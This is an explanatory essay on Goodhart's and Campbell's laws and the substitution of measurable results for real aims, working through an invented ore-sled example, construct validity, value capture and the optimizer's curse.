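# Substituting measurable results for the outcomes people care about

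## How a measurable result takes the place of an aim: the ore sled

People who want an outcome that is hard to state or measure often work towards a result they can define and check instead. For example, a government that wants educated children tracks test scores, and a doctor who wants a patient to live longer treats the patient's blood pressure. The result and the outcome usually improve together, which is why people chose the result, but effort spent on the result can also leave the outcome unchanged or make it worse. Economists usually call this problem Goodhart's law, and critics of school testing usually call it Campbell's law. Both names go back to papers from the 1970s.

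In an imaginary mine, the miners use sleds to get ore down a mountain. A faster sled is easy to ask for. Everyone understands the request, anyone with a watch can check the result, and two builders who disagree about whose sled is better can settle it in an afternoon. So speed becomes the goal. The amount of ore that reaches the bottom also depends on whether the sled holds together on the way down, but nobody has a way to measure that, and the builders stop thinking about it.

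### What the faster sled delivers

The numbers here are invented. Each run carries 100 kg and takes 20 minutes for loading and hauling the sled back up, plus the time of the descent. When a sled breaks, the miners lose the load and another 180 minutes. Sled A comes down in 10 minutes and breaks once in 200 runs. Sled B takes 8 minutes and breaks once in 100. Sled C takes 5 minutes and breaks once in 10.

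Ten average runs of C take 250 minutes at 25 minutes each, and the one break adds 180. Nine loads arrive in those 430 minutes, which is 900 kg, or 126 kg an hour. The same calculation gives 9,900 kg in 2,980 minutes for 100 runs of B, and 19,900 kg in 6,180 minutes for 200 runs of A.

| Sled | Descent | Breaks | Kg per hour if it never broke | Kg per hour delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 min | 1 run in 200 | 200 | 193 |
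| B | 8 min | 1 run in 100 | 214 | 199 |
| C | 5 min | 1 run in 10 | 240 | 126 |

Going from A to B saves 2 minutes a run but adds an average of 0.9 minutes of breakdowns and loses another half a kilogram of ore, so delivery rises by about 3%. Going from B to C saves 3 minutes a run but adds 16.2 minutes of breakdowns and loses another 9 kg of ore, so delivery falls by 37%. Someone who looked only at descent times would have expected the second change to help more than the first.

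A faster descent increases the ore delivered per hour if the sled breaks no more often. A sled with a descent of *d* minutes and a chance *p* of breaking delivers 6,000(1 − *p*) / (20 + *d* + 180*p*) kg an hour. A 5-minute sled would therefore match B if it broke about once in 41 runs, and beat B if it broke less often. Perhaps the builders could have made such a sled, but they had no reason to try.

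The miners are also less foolish than they look, because one run is enough to time a sled, but learning how often it breaks takes many more. Five trial runs of C would pass without a break 59% of the time. Telling A from B is harder still. After 100 runs of each, or about fifty hours of work per sled, the chance of seeing at least one break is 39% for A and 63% for B, so it would often be unclear which is stronger.

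In this example, the miners should weigh the ore at the bottom instead of timing the sleds, and over a season they would discover the problem with sled C. But their aim is unusually easy to measure. Education can't be measured so directly, and a patient's survival may take decades to observe. Even kilograms per hour would leave things out, such as whether the ore arrives as dust or the riders break their legs.

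### The terms

The *aim* is the outcome people care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this example, the aim is usable ore at the foot of the mountain. The *measure* is a well-defined, observable result that people use to judge progress towards the aim, in this case the descent time. Much of the literature calls this a "proxy".

An *operationalisation* is a fixed procedure for turning a vague aim into something observable. The miners might decide that "a better sled" means the one that takes less time to travel between two posts, on the same slope, with a standard load. This step lets the two builders settle their argument, but it can lead to *substitution*, the mistake of treating the measure as if it were the aim, in thought or in action. The miners make this mistake if they call C the best sled on the mountain without asking how much ore it brings down.

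Strength is an *unmeasured feature*, meaning that it matters to the aim but is not part of the measure. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard people search, select or change the options to raise the measure. Ordering fifty prototypes, keeping the quickest and then shaving its runners applies far more pressure than picking the quicker of two sleds already in the shed.

### Oversight, pressure and cheating

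The sled story contains an oversight and a harmful result, and people often add a cheat when they tell such stories. Distinguishing the three is useful because each can occur without the others and their remedies differ.

If the miners have never thought about strength, that is an honest oversight and may do no harm on its own. Miners who own only A and B and choose between them by time will correctly choose B.

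A *Goodhart effect* occurs when the link between a measure and an aim weakens or reverses once people pursue the measure. A faster sled meant more ore from A to B, but less from B to C. This can happen even when everyone remembers the aim and the risks. Fifty builders might all know that runners can crack, and each might make the sled he believes will hold. If the miners keep the fastest one, it will tend to come from the builder who was most optimistic about thin wood, and it will tend to break more often than he expected. Selecting for speed causes this problem even though everyone acts in good faith.

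*Constructing Goodhart*, a post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, explains why the link holds at first and fails later, using a nail factory measured by the number of nails it makes. If the factory starts from a random mould, a change that raises the number of nails is as likely to improve their other qualities as to harm them. If the mould makes giant useless nails, for example, shrinking it gives more nails and better ones. Similarly, the first crude sled probably both drags and cracks, and a straighter pair of runners cures both. But real designs do not start out random, because people have already worked on them. Once the builders have used up improvements that help with everything, they can gain speed only by making something else worse, and the first quality to suffer will be one that nobody is measuring. The harm therefore arrives late, after a run of real successes has given everyone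 good reason to trust the watch.

*Don't over-optimize things*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar case from office life. Bob, an eager assistant, wants to get a traveller to a hotel as quickly as he can. He sensibly starts by comparing a taxi, which takes about 90 minutes, with a train, which takes 100 including the wait and the travel at each end. Then he finds a helicopter that takes 65 minutes and a driver who can do it in 60 by ignoring the speed limit. Having a speeding driver take the traveller to the helicopter cuts the time to 57. The successive improvements save 25, 5 and 3 minutes, while the expense and danger, which Bob doesn't measure, keep rising. Bob is acting in good faith, doing what he thinks a good assistant does.

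*Gaming* is deliberately raising the measure in ways one knows do not serve the aim. A builder games the sled trials if he brings a special light sled on timing day, or has a friend start the watch late. The usual example is a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made and responded by making a great many tiny ones. GreaterWrong's reference entry *Goodhart's Law* presents this story as one form of the law, and the story does fit the entry's broad definition, which is that a proxy "will cease to be a good proxy" once it becomes the target of optimisation pressure. The sled case differs from the shoe story in an important way. Somebody at the factory knew that the shoes were useless, so an honest manager or a decent inspector would have helped. An inspector at the mine could check the watch, the slope and the load and find nothing wrong, because sled C really is the fastest.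 The entry's wording is also too strong for the sled case, since pressure on speed did no harm until the builders had gone past B.

The line between honest effort and gaming is not always sharp. Radix UK's *Big data*, an article on targets, describes frontline staff who learn to make their figures look better without necessarily faking them. *The natural state is Goodhart*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes the whole process happening within one well-meaning person. The writer was talking through a problem with a mentor, who said aloud when a remark was helpful. This interrupted the conversation, so the mentor switched to snapping her fingers. The writer then noticed an urge to say whatever would earn a snap instead of trying to solve the problem. This is one person's recollection and doesn't show how common such a drift is, but it suggests that the problem can arise without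 two parties whose interests are opposed.

### Goodhart, Campbell and the sentence everyone quotes

The idea has several origins. In his 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, Jerome Ravetz discussed how people can game systems, especially when a task's goals are complex or subtle. A skilled person doing such a task may pursue his own goals at the expense of the one his employers gave him. Ravetz did not state a law, and what he described is close to gaming in the sense above.

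The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it will attract corruption, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. His example was the school test. Test scores may be a valuable sign of general achievement under ordinary teaching, but when they become the goal of the teaching, they lose that value and the teaching suffers as well. People usually cite Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, but he had presented a version at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. If that version already contained this principle, he preceded Goodhart by more than a year. Jeffery Rodamar, who has studied who came first, traces Campbell's formulations back to 1969.

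Charles Goodhart worked on the problem of inflation as an economist at the Bank of England. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his original paper, Goodhart (1984) called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". He later told the story in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog. Central banks could not control inflation directly, so in the early 1970s they began to steer by the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income in cash terms, and so to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the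 measures that the banks had chosen as targets. He repeats a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, then governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

Selection could explain some of this observation. If a bank picks the steadiest of several series, part of that steadiness will have been luck, so the chosen series can be expected to lose the most steadiness even if nobody tries to control anything. Luck would not explain a chosen series becoming *less* reliable than the rest, but it is unclear from Goodhart's recollection which of these he saw. He described the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on "just some limited empirical observation".

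At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The bank's bibliography lists his paper on the British experience as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. The proceedings were published in 1976, which is one reason the dates in citations vary.

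The mechanism Goodhart had in mind differs from the one in the sled story because banks, unlike wood, react to the rules imposed on them. McIntyre (2000), a page by a Cambridge mathematician, quotes an encyclopaedia's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. If the authorities restrain one kind of deposit, business moves to another kind that the official count leaves out. This is close to the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, which holds that past relationships are a bad guide to the effects of a new policy because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In *Goodhart’s law*, Goodhart accepts the similarity and adds the less often repeated point that the authorities respond to the target too. Once they have announced it, they want to show that they have hit it, and they may go easy on people they can see manipulating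 the figures.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." She was rewording a rule from Hoskin (1996), *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, "that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", which Hoskin treated as an inevitable by-product of modern accountability. Strathern's paper, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), was about the spread of audit in British universities. She observed that auditors substituted one thing for another by examining the institution's provision for education more than the education of the students.

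Some later explanations of Goodhart's law move further from his own sentence, and they don't fit the sled either. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, says that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. McIntyre compares the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle because measuring a system usually disturbs it. But miners could time their sleds for years out of curiosity without breaking any more runners, because the harm occurs only when somebody acts on the times.

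The older wordings also disagree about what goes wrong. *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, a short 2026 note by alexwlchan, says that Goodhart's law is about the value of a measure, while Campbell's is about the pressure and corruption that a measure causes. It adds Cat Hicks's remark that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart's law mostly mean Campbell's. This seems right, and the difference matters for testing the claims. Goodhart asserted that a correlation would fail, and Strathern that a measure would stop being informative. Only Campbell asserted that the thing people care about would itself get worse.

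A measure can fail in Strathern's sense even when the aim is met very well. Her example was the upper second, the degree class British students call a 2:1. The more everyone expects a 2:1, the less an employer can learn from it about the person who holds it. This would be true whether the examiners had become more lenient or the students had all learned more.

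## Philosophical arguments for and against working with defined results

An employer who complains that a 2:1 is no longer very informative assumes that the degree ought to reflect something else, such as how much the student learned. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, thought people made such assumptions too easily. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he wrote that we mean by any concept "nothing more than a set of operations", referring to the steps taken to measure it. This view became known as operationalism. Taken strictly, it implies that there is nothing separate from the measure that the measure could fail to capture.

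Few philosophers now accept the strict version, but Bridgman had good reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces them partly to a problem in his laboratory. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and at those pressures every known gauge broke. He couldn't say what pressure he had reached until he invented a new way to measure it, and he had to do this again each time he broke his own record. Einstein also inspired him. Physicists had long talked about distant events happening "at the same time" without asking how anyone would check. Einstein proposed sending light from each event to the midpoint between them and seeing whether the beams arrive together. Bridgman thought that if physicists had insisted on such procedures from the start, they would not have needed a revolution.

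Bridgman's main example was length. A ruler works for objects of roughly human size, but nobody can lay one to the moon, so astronomers time a beam of light there and back. They can't do that for distant stars, so they rely on longer chains of inference. Bridgman held that these were strictly different concepts, which could share a name only if the procedures agreed wherever more than one of them worked. Asking how a term would be measured is useful for anyone with a vague aim. If two officials disagree about whether a school has improved, asking each what evidence he would check may show that they mean different things by "improved".

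A defined procedure is also easy to teach and repeat. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, needed to control how hungry they were, so he treated hunger as the time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but a new assistant can quickly learn to withhold food for a set number of hours and another laboratory can repeat the procedure, which isn't true of an instruction to make the rats "quite hungry".

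### What a repeatable sled run teaches

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), makes a different argument for defined results in *Science in a High-Dimensional World*. He also uses the example of a sled, and imagines early scientists who want to know what determines its speed down a slope. For all they know, it could depend on any of billions of things, including the angle of the hill, the phase of the moon, a curse on the sled or the feet of foxes running through the woods. So they standardise the sled, the weights and the surface, and after trial and error they find that the sled reaches the same speed every time if they hold about a dozen variables fixed.

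Wentworth argues that this is useful, even though no real hill is a smooth plank at a fixed angle, because the scientists have learned which variables they need. If a dozen variables predict the speed perfectly, nothing else can add any information about it once those are known, so the scientists can ignore the foxes and the moon without testing them separately. Similarly, if the dozen predict the speed to within 1%, everything else can affect only the remaining 1%. Rain still matters, but only by changing one of those variables, such as the surface.

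Wentworth contrasts two biologists to show why this is valuable. One adds a compound to a yeast culture and checks whether it grows faster. The other notices that some of her apparently identical cultures flourish while others die, searches for the difference, and finds that starting from cells of the same age removes most of the variation. Wentworth thinks the second kind of work has far more lasting value. A reader of the post replied that most medical research is the first kind, since doctors mainly want to know whether a treatment helps and can manage without a full list of causes. That seems a fair criticism of the ranking, but it doesn't affect the logic of the sled experiment.

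A more important limit for the miners follows from the post's own reasoning. The dozen variables make everything else irrelevant to speed, but not necessarily to other outcomes. A hidden knot in a runner might not affect speed until the runner snaps, so the builders could predict descent times almost perfectly and know nothing about breakages. To find out what causes breakages, they would have to start again with breakage as the outcome.

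Wentworth also considers variables that the scientists hold fixed by accident, such as air pressure. He argues that if every laboratory holds something fixed, it probably stays fixed outside the laboratory too, so the results will generally apply unless someone takes a sled into space. This is reasonable for the sleds people already use, but less reassuring once builders compete on speed, because competition leads them to use thinner runners than anyone has tried.

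### Why one procedure can't settle what a word means

Bridgman himself later retreated from his position. In 1938 he conceded that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and at a 1953 symposium on operationalism he said he felt he had "created a Frankenstein". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one of the main objections, as put by the philosopher Donald Gillies. If a procedure defines a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the procedure measures the concept well, because it does so automatically. If speed defines a better sled, then sled C is the best on the mountain, and the wreckage is irrelevant.

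Strict operationalism rules out asking whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Psychologists needed to ask this because they had tests for qualities that nobody could observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out how to answer the question. An employer who uses a block test to predict job performance can check the scores against the work, and doesn't care what the test "really" measures. But there is no such check for anxiety. Even for hunger, hours without food is only a rough guide to an animal's need, since it ignores how much energy the animal has used. A construct is the attribute a test is supposed to reflect, and *construct validity* is how far the evidence supports reading the test that way.

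Their example is an imaginary test, X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) Perhaps X measures proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore looks for results that would be expected under one interpretation but not the other. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt his thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety score highest and psychopaths lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition interpretation unlikely. No single result establishes that X measures anxiety, but together the results would be hard to explain if it didn't.

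Cronbach and Meehl called the set of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations a *nomological network*. Relying on such a network makes failures hard to interpret. If two tests of the same quality disagree, the fault might lie in either test or in the idea of the quality. It also makes validity a matter of degree, and investigators can often only estimate its upper and lower bounds. Suppose "creativity" means something independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 36%. That share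 then lies between 36% and 84%, a wide range for a test that employers might use to decide whom to hire.

They also discussed coaching, two decades before Campbell warned about teaching to the test. If coaching improves both a pupil's scores and his schoolwork, the test still looks like a good measure of intellectual functioning. If it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure. The same applies to a questionnaire whose results change when people try to impress an employer rather than answer truthfully. So evidence that a measure is valid when nothing depends on the results doesn't show that it will stay valid when something depends on them.

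All this is a lot of work, and people seem to seldom do it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test their measures against a network as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

### Treating a score as a thing

Reification means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing in the world. It differs from substitution, which concerns what people try to achieve. For example, someone can reify intelligence scores without wanting to raise anyone's score.

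Cronbach and Meehl describe how a psychologist can misinterpret a factor, a statistical summary of what several correlated tests have in common. In their example, a psychologist gives people seven tests and finds that scores on four of them (vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities) are correlated. He extracts the common factor, looks at the tests and decides that intelligence is skill with words. Further evidence supports this, since people with low scores also struggle to express themselves and misread complicated directions. But performance on a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the examiner explains in mime, turns out to depend strongly on the same factor. The correlations were real, but the psychologist had misinterpreted what the tests had in common. Cronbach and Meehl do not object to calling factors "real dimensions" of the mind, but they say that anyone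 who does so takes on a substantial burden of proof.

Attaching a number to something makes this mistake easier. Bridgman warned that because the number line goes on forever, people assume that the quantity does too. The potter Josiah Wedgwood's kilns, for example, were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass, so no thermometer worked in them. He noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures, assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to the heat, and used it to make a temperature scale. When he later converted this scale to Fahrenheit, his air furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Daniell objected that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, so its melting point could hardly be four and a half times as high as red heat, as Wedgwood's figures implied. The five digits made the result look like a more exact version of an ordinary temperature, but it was a guess about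 how clay behaves.

A strict operationalist thinks there is nothing to measure beyond the score, while someone who reifies the score is certain that there is and that the score measures it. These are opposite mistakes, but in practice neither person has any reason to check whether the score measures something beyond itself.

### How a public version of a value takes over

C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, worries about what measures do to the people who adopt them. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, defines the process in three steps:

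1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. They enter a setting that presents an explicit version of some value, typically simplified, standardised or in numbers.
3. That version, without any adjustment, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

Nguyen opens with a couple who went on a long European holiday with his relative and wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They skipped the opera because it involved too few steps and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but steps were the only one of the three with a number. He summed up the last stage of this process in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026): "the simplified version takes over".

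A man who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy can aim for a number of steps each day, ask himself after a few months whether he feels better, and drop the target if he doesn't. Nguyen doesn't count this as capture, because the man still judges the target by his fuller idea of health. Nguyen also excludes a student who wants to work on immigration reform, knows that a prestigious law school would help, and weighs prestige against what each school teaches.

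People can also be captured without noticing any change in their values. An academic may sincerely say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each paper by its citations and write more like the ones that did well. Nguyen calls this *application capture*. The term fits the miners best, since they would still say they want ore if asked.

Nguyen takes his main evidence from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank law schools, different schools specialised in academic research, corporate work or serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. Afterwards, a school that followed an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most schools gave in to this pressure. This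 need not be value capture, because administrators could hate the rankings and still have to try to rise in them. Nguyen thinks the applicants are the clearer case, since Espeland and Sauder found that most of them seemed to care about the rank itself.

It is hard to be sure of this. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants, and people who discuss law schools online may be unusually interested in rankings. Employers also look at a school's rank, so an applicant who talks only about rank might be thinking sensibly about jobs. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is better evidence in one respect because nobody attached money to it. The committee behind it published a long report calling the ranking a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored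 the report and worked hard to move up the list. But a minister still gains something other than money by announcing that his country has risen ten places.

Nguyen argues that capture can harm people even when nobody has forced or fooled them. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want extra motivation, and he accepts that they often get it. But he thinks they lose the chance to adjust a value to fit themselves. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of working up the scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He changed his goal to climbing elegantly and with control, and he flourished, though other climbers are happy with the difficulty scale. He could try a goal, notice how it affected his life and revise it, but people who adopt a Fitbit's count or a magazine's law school ranking as their goal cannot revise how it is calculated.

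### Why institutions prefer the acre to the hide

Nguyen thinks that just choosing better measures won't solve the problem, and he relies on two writers about institutions to explain why.

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that numbers are useful to large organisations because someone has removed the context from them. A colleague's written judgement may be subtle, but readers need to know a lot about the colleague and the subject to interpret it. A number can pass between strangers and be added to other numbers. Nguyen reports Porter's example of the hide, an old English measure of land equal to the amount that would support an average family. If a family needs 40 acres in a fertile valley and 160 acres on dry upland, a king who gives each soldier 100 acres gives those in the valley two and a half times what a family needs and those on the upland less than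 two thirds. Giving each a hide would treat them equally. But only locals know how much land makes a hide in each place, so a distant official can't administer hides or tell when someone has cheated him. As government became more centralised, the acre replaced the hide, although it was less closely related to what people wanted land for.

James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State*, described the same thing from the official's side. Officials in a large institution can act only on information that someone has put into a standard form. Scott called such information *legible*. Grades are an example. Teachers who wanted only to help students learn could write comments for each one and never rank them, but an admissions officer can't sort five thousand sets of comments in a spreadsheet. Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who studied the history of American grading, concluded that standardised grades spread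 because administrators and employers needed them.

Even without bad intentions or an outside institution, people can substitute measurable results for the outcomes they care about. Nguyen tells a story, which he says is slightly fictionalised, about joining a campaign to defend the humanities at a university. The members needed demands that the administration would understand and that a changing group of representatives could follow for years. They settled on 5% more humanities posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour among the faculty. Nguyen also wanted to ask for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but no one could think of a way to track those. He calls this *value swamping*, to distinguish it from adopting somebody else's measure.

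Porter and Scott's explanation also fits the ore sled, because the miners, the builders and whoever paid them could all discuss speed without first agreeing about wood.

If they are right, a measure can't easily serve both purposes. The acre means the same everywhere, which makes it useful to the king but not to the soldier. Nguyen still thinks shared targets are worthwhile for reducing carbon emissions or vaccinating a population, where millions of people have to coordinate, but he finds it much harder to see what anyone gains from a shared target for fitness or taste in music.

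### What a vague aim can hide

The real alternative to a faulty measure is somebody's opinion, though critics often compare the measure to an ideal judge who understands the aim perfectly. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one patient as rigid, though the patient did nothing rigid on the test. When they ask why, they learn that the patient was rather easy-going but had leaned over to straighten a blotter on the desk. Although the psychiatrist was an expert using his full judgement, his rating was no better founded than the test.

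A vague standard also makes favouritism easier. The local man who decides how much land makes a hide can give his cousins extra and say that their soil is poor. If he had promised them ten acres, anyone with a measuring chain could check whether he gave them more. Similarly, choosing a law school by visiting and talking to people was presumably easier for applicants who already knew some lawyers. Someone could regret what the rankings did to the schools and still think that they helped applicants who didn't know any.

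Nguyen's own remedy has this problem. He changed his goal in climbing after failing to make progress on the difficulty scale. He says the new goal suited him better, and there is no reason to doubt him, but a person making excuses would have done the same. This doesn't matter for a hobby, but people would be right to be suspicious if a hospital with poor survival rates announced that it had come to value a more personal vision of care.

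Sometimes a measure corrects the idea it was meant to serve. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which began as the observation that some things feel hotter than others. The height of a column of mercury has no obvious connection with that feeling, but the two roughly agreed. People reading the thermometer also agreed with each other, and they found regularities in other facts, such as samples of the same material melting at nearly the same reading. Eventually physicists explained why mercury expands when heated. By then nobody thought a thermometer was wrong because a room felt warmer than it showed. The thermometer had replaced feeling as the standard, and people understood heat better as a result.

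Cronbach and Meehl give a similar but less convincing account of intelligence tests. Psychologists first trusted the Binet scale because children's scores agreed with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would keep the score and look for something that distorted the teachers' judgement or held back the child's work. One such child is little evidence against the test. But people had many independent regularities as grounds for trusting the thermometer over their sense of touch, and they need something comparable before trusting a test over three people who see the child every day. Without it, they are treating the test as a measure that no evidence can count against.

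### Using a measure as evidence

The obvious compromise is to use a measure as evidence about the aim without letting it define the aim. Several philosophers have suggested versions of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Uljana Feest's view that the better operationist psychologists already worked this way. On her account, when they defined hunger as hours without food, they were provisionally choosing which observations to treat as signs of hunger. Mario Bunge thought that "operational definition" was the wrong name, and that people should speak of "indicator hypotheses". A hypothesis can be false, so calling it one at least encourages people to test it. Someone who reviews his step target every few months is likewise treating it as a revisable indicator of his health.

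This compromise answers the logical objections to measures, since people can time a sled without believing that speed is all that makes it good. But it assumes that people can keep the distinction in mind while working towards the number every day. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that goal. How often this happens is a question for psychologists, who have studied it as surrogation. The compromise also requires some other way to judge the aim, however rough, because otherwise people will just review the same number again. It also does nothing about selection, which misled the miners even though all fifty builders were honest and remembered the aim.

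### Definitions that survive pressure

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth argues that some definitions match an idea so well that the match holds however hard people optimize for the definition. He calls such a definition a "true name". If the aim has a true name, people can optimize for it without causing a Goodhart effect.

His example is a secure device that gives off a faint radio signal. The designers want the signal to reveal nothing about what happens inside, so they make sure it has zero correlation with the internal signals. Later an attacker extracts the secrets with more complicated statistics. This is possible because correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero, but anyone listening can tell whether the internal signal was 0.

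The designers should have required zero *mutual information*. This quantity measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the form of the relationship:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Mutual information is zero only when the two are independent, and Wentworth says that in that case it doesn't matter how hard the attacker tries. In the small example above, the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the internal signal.

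A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* called this "flat out wrong". If the device's power use is high or low at random, and the radio gives off a 1 whenever the power use and a bit of the secret key differ, then neither signal alone reveals anything about the key, but someone who has both can work it out exactly. The designers could fix the definition by requiring zero mutual information between the key and everything the attacker can observe, taken together. They would still need a complete list of what the attacker can observe, which the formula doesn't provide, and any feature missing from that list could still leak the key.

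Wentworth offers two ways to recognise a true name. It keeps turning up in unrelated places, and it has reliable relationships with other well-defined quantities, as force does with mass and acceleration. He lists temperature, pressure and length among the vague intuitions that people eventually made exact. Bridgman would have questioned length, his chief example of a concept that changes with scale and may mean nothing inside an electron. A true name may be reliable only over the range where people have tested it, and optimisation pressure tends to push things out of that range.

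A simpler difficulty is that an exact definition can be of the wrong thing. A sled's speed is a length divided by a time, so it is about as well defined as anything can be, and the builders can't change what it means however hard they try. But the miners wanted something other than speed, so having its true name didn't help them. They needed an exact definition of their aim, and it isn't clear that aims like education or health have one.

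Another commenter pressed this objection about human values, which he thought were messy at every level. Wentworth replied that things often look messy until someone finds the right way to describe them, as he had found with biology. He added that what makes a nail valuable is complicated, yet competitive markets and sellers' reputations produce good nails without anyone writing the definition down, and economists can describe markets and reputations in clean mathematics. Nails are a favourable case, though, because a buyer finds out within minutes that a nail bends, whereas the parents of a badly taught child may not find out for years.

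*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post from May 2026, argues that it is very hard to find a principled line between advising someone and manipulating him, because what a person wants is partly undecided and other people can change it. Nguyen similarly assumes, in the first step of his definition, that people's values may still be forming when the measure arrives. If so, what someone wants may be too unsettled to define exactly. Wentworth says that if many clever people with strong incentives tried to find a clean definition and failed, he would take that as evidence that the messiness is real. He adds that few people have the skill, so the failures so far are weak evidence, but he doesn't say how many more would be enough.

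## Statistical models of choosing by an imperfect measure

Few people have an exact definition of their aim, so most choose by a measure that is partly wrong. How much this costs them depends on what kind of error the measure contains. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the problem with one equation:

M = G + ξ

In the equation M = G + ξ, M is an option's score on the measure, G is how well the option serves the aim, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. The sleds fit this equation if M is the ore per hour that a sled would deliver if it never broke, which depends only on its descent time, and G is the ore per hour it does deliver. For sled A, 200 = 193 + 7. For B, 214 = 199 + 15, and for C, 240 = 126 + 114. Miners who choose the highest M get C, which comes first only because its error is so large.

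The equation assumes very little, because ξ is just the measure minus the aim. The results depend on further assumptions about ξ. The most important is *independence*, which means that an option's real quality carries no information about its error. Independence is false for the sleds, since the worst one has by far the largest error, but assuming it makes the mathematics much easier.

### Why a high score disappoints

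Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed (on a bell curve), each with mean zero. Their variances, Var(G) and Var(ξ), are their average squared distances from the mean. E[G | M = m] is how much of the aim an option that scores m will deliver on average.

Let k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)), and split G into kM and a remainder, G − kM. The covariance of G with M is Var(G), because ξ has nothing to do with G, and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(ξ). The covariance of the remainder with M is therefore Var(G) − k(Var(G) + Var(ξ)), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the score reveals nothing about the remainder, and the remainder still averages zero. That leaves only the other part:

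E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

If the two variances are equal, the aim and the error contribute equally to the score on average, so an option that scores 4 can be expected to deliver 2. If both variances are 1, the chance that it delivers 4 or more is about 1 in 430.

The option that scores 4 is still the right one to choose. An option that scores 2 will deliver 1 on average, and the option that scores 4 is the better of the two 84% of the time. A higher score always means a higher expected value of the aim, so on average the chooser gets less than the score but more than a lower-scoring option would have given.

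Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this disappointment in people who estimate the value of several options and choose the option with the highest estimate. If three options are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. This average error shrinks as the differences between the options' true values grow. When the true values are 1 apart, the highest estimate is 0.54 too high on average, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

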